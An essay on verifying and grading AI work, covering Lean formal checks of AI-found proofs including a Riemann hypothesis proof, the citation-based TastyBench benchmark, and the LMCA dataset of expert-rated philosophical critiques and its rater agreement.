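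Sometimes no other expert can judge a proof. In 2020, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked specialists in the proof assistant Lean to check one of his proofs because, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. Half a year later, the computer check confirmed that he had been right.

AI proofs have made this kind of check much more common. By January 2026, people working with AI had proved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős and put the proofs into Lean, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, which develops Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how, in September, OpenAI put its whole solution of the Navier–Stokes problem into Lean and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster reported Lean-verified proofs from a rival project.

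We can't tell from these successes how often mathematicians misjudge AI proofs, because people publicise the proofs that pass. An evaluator could find out by giving mathematicians a mix of AI proofs in ordinary prose, including some that had failed when someone tried to formalise them in Lean, and counting how many they judged correctly. Such proofs would make good test items with known answers, including some with subtle errors that nobody had to plant.

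A computer check can establish that a proof is correct without expert readers, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in it. So there was no expert verdict on the reasoning to compare with the computer check, and mathematicians are now studying an argument they already know to be valid.

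Outsiders can repeat much of the check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran one independent program, nanoda, which accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Anyone with a suitable computer could do the same without understanding the mathematics, so this evidence is shared even in the strictest sense. Two of the checking programs have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The others were written separately and in different languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug.

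Before this proof, Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (March 2026) argued that a very skilled person must check an AI's answer when nobody can survey the steps that led to it. This is no longer true for the steps of a formal proof. But Schliesser also expected that people would have to maintain the checking tools, and they still do.

People also have to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. If someone had mistakenly stated the hypothesis only for zeros whose real part is greater than 2, it would be true but worthless, because the zeta function has no such zeros. It would also be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how a formal statement of the hypothesis was added to Mathlib. People wrote that statement before there was a proof,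 so nobody could have adjusted it to suit one. Software confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's version, and Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A wrongly worded version would probably have failed that test.

Experts must still judge whether Mathlib's version matches what Riemann meant, but they are judging a short definition that many mathematicians can read, whereas nobody could read 17 million lines. The first view fits this verdict well, because a number theorist can see from the definition that it is right.

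Lean doesn't test for importance or elegance either. It would accept 17 million lines about an unimportant question, and it accepts a clumsy proof as readily as a short one. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, but it requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians may easily accept the proof now that it has passed Lean's check, but they will still have to judge which of its ideas are worth teaching and using elsewhere.

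### When the result is a proxy

It can take decades to see whether a paper changed its field, so researchers look for an earlier sign. TastyBench, a small benchmark of research taste, uses citation growth. It covers 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models with reinforcement learning, ranked by how fast their citations grew over the first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and all three were about equally bad at predicting the ranking.

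This may reflect how citations work more than it reflects taste. A paper with a small change to a training method that anyone can copy in an afternoon may collect citations several times as fast as one showing that a popular way of testing models is flawed, even if the second paper saves the field from years of misleading results. Papers also collect citations faster when they have famous authors, fashionable topics or good timing, and a citation that attacks a paper counts the same as one that builds on it. The benchmark left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, so it could not include good work that went unnoticed.

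The creators knew the measure was flawed, and chose it partly because it favours improvements that other researchers can quickly reuse, which are reasonable to want to predict. But they didn't have human experts make the same predictions, so we can't tell whether the models lack a skill that experts have or nobody could predict the ranking from a summary of the idea. If experts also did badly, their defenders could fairly say that experts judge quality, not popularity. A better proxy for these 38 papers would be whether each method still works when an independent team tries it. That would take more work, but it would be closer to what graders claim to judge.

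### Grading philosophical arguments

Philosophers have argued about free will for centuries, and graders won't be able to check by experiment who was right. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore grade arguments and leave the conclusions open. Their dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that it has trouble with infinite amounts of happiness, and that this objection is irrelevant to a text that discusses only finite cases.

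One example argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what she believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the moral claim enters with the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true means that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same three raters gave this second critique between 0.95 and 1.

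Raters score how central the attacked point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, whether its claims are correct and how clear it is, among other things, and then give an overall rating. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the LMCA dataset had 1,461 critiques of 560 texts by August 2026. One researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated all but 16 of the critiques, and other people gave about a third of the 2,140 ratings. A model's performance on LMCA therefore depends largely on how well it agrees with Cooper.

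Cooper and colleagues tested how far other people agree with her. Four to six people rated a random set of 52 critiques without seeing one another's ratings, and Cooper did not know which critiques were in the set. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours and were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On a combined measure from 0 to 1, their first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.17.

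Some of that closeness is automatic, because each person's ratings are part of the average, and some may come from the discussion itself, as the TASTE team feared. A comparison that doesn't use an average is more convincing. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

Because people's ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would not match them exactly. Epoch AI, which reports LMCA scores, gives the dataset's estimated ceiling as a correlation of about 0.85 between a judge's overall ratings and the experts'. This implies that roughly 72% of the variance in the experts' ratings (0.85 squared) would reflect something stable and the rest would be noise. Two equally noisy experts would then correlate at about 0.72 with each other. In August 2026 the best models were well below the ceiling.

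The correlation of 0.72 is high for expert grading, but it depends on which critiques are in the dataset. Many are plainly bad, and the average overall rating in the 2025 version was only a little above 0.3. Raters can easily agree that a confused critique is worse than a brilliant one. If the dataset contained only critiques good enough for a philosophy journal, the correlation would probably be much lower. The raters also found it harder to justify an exact score for strength in the middle of the scale than near the ends.

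The stable part of the ratings could also reflect something other than quality. The raters did not see where a critique came from, but Cooper and colleagues admit that they could often tell when a model had written it, and model-written critiques are disproportionately weak. A judge could therefore do fairly well by marking down anything that sounded like a language model. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides some evidence against this explanation. A fairly small model trained on some of the ratings predicted the others better than it had before training, even after the critiques had been reworded. In one test with longer training, the model's ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053, and from 0.098 to 0.055 when the critiques were in Mandarin. So the ratings follow a pattern that persists when the wording or even the language changes, but that pattern could still be a consistent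 prejudice against certain kinds of argument.

The raters' discussions settled most of their large disagreements, which is some evidence that they were tracking the quality of arguments. In one case, raters largely agreed about the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. They weren't just rewarding a conclusion they liked in that case, but one critique isn't enough to establish how often this happens. The three large disagreements that remained were about how to read a text, how compelling an imagined example was, and whether the text had already allowed for the objection. The raters' intuitions clearly mattered in the disagreement about the example, and a panel with different intuitions might have rated many such critiques differently.

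Astrologers rating one another's arguments might agree that an objection is weak because it overlooks the position of Saturn. Their agreement would show that they had learned the same rules of argument, but they could agree without any later event confirming their judgments. Philosophers are better placed because some of their critiques depend on points of logic that people outside their circle can check. For example, anyone who thinks carefully about Aunt Dahlia can see that reporting a belief does not endorse it. An evaluator could collect such critiques, have logicians establish which ones succeed, and test the raters on them, as the third view recommends. A rater who did well would deserve some trust on questions of logic, though not necessarily on whether an imagined example is compelling.

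For the remaining critiques, the most useful next step would be to have philosophers from other traditions rate the same 52 without joining the discussion. If their ratings correlated with Cooper's at around 0.7, the pattern would reflect more than one small group's taste, and readers who already trust academic philosophy could rely on the ratings. The agreement would not give doubters a new reason to believe that philosophers' arguments lead to the truth.
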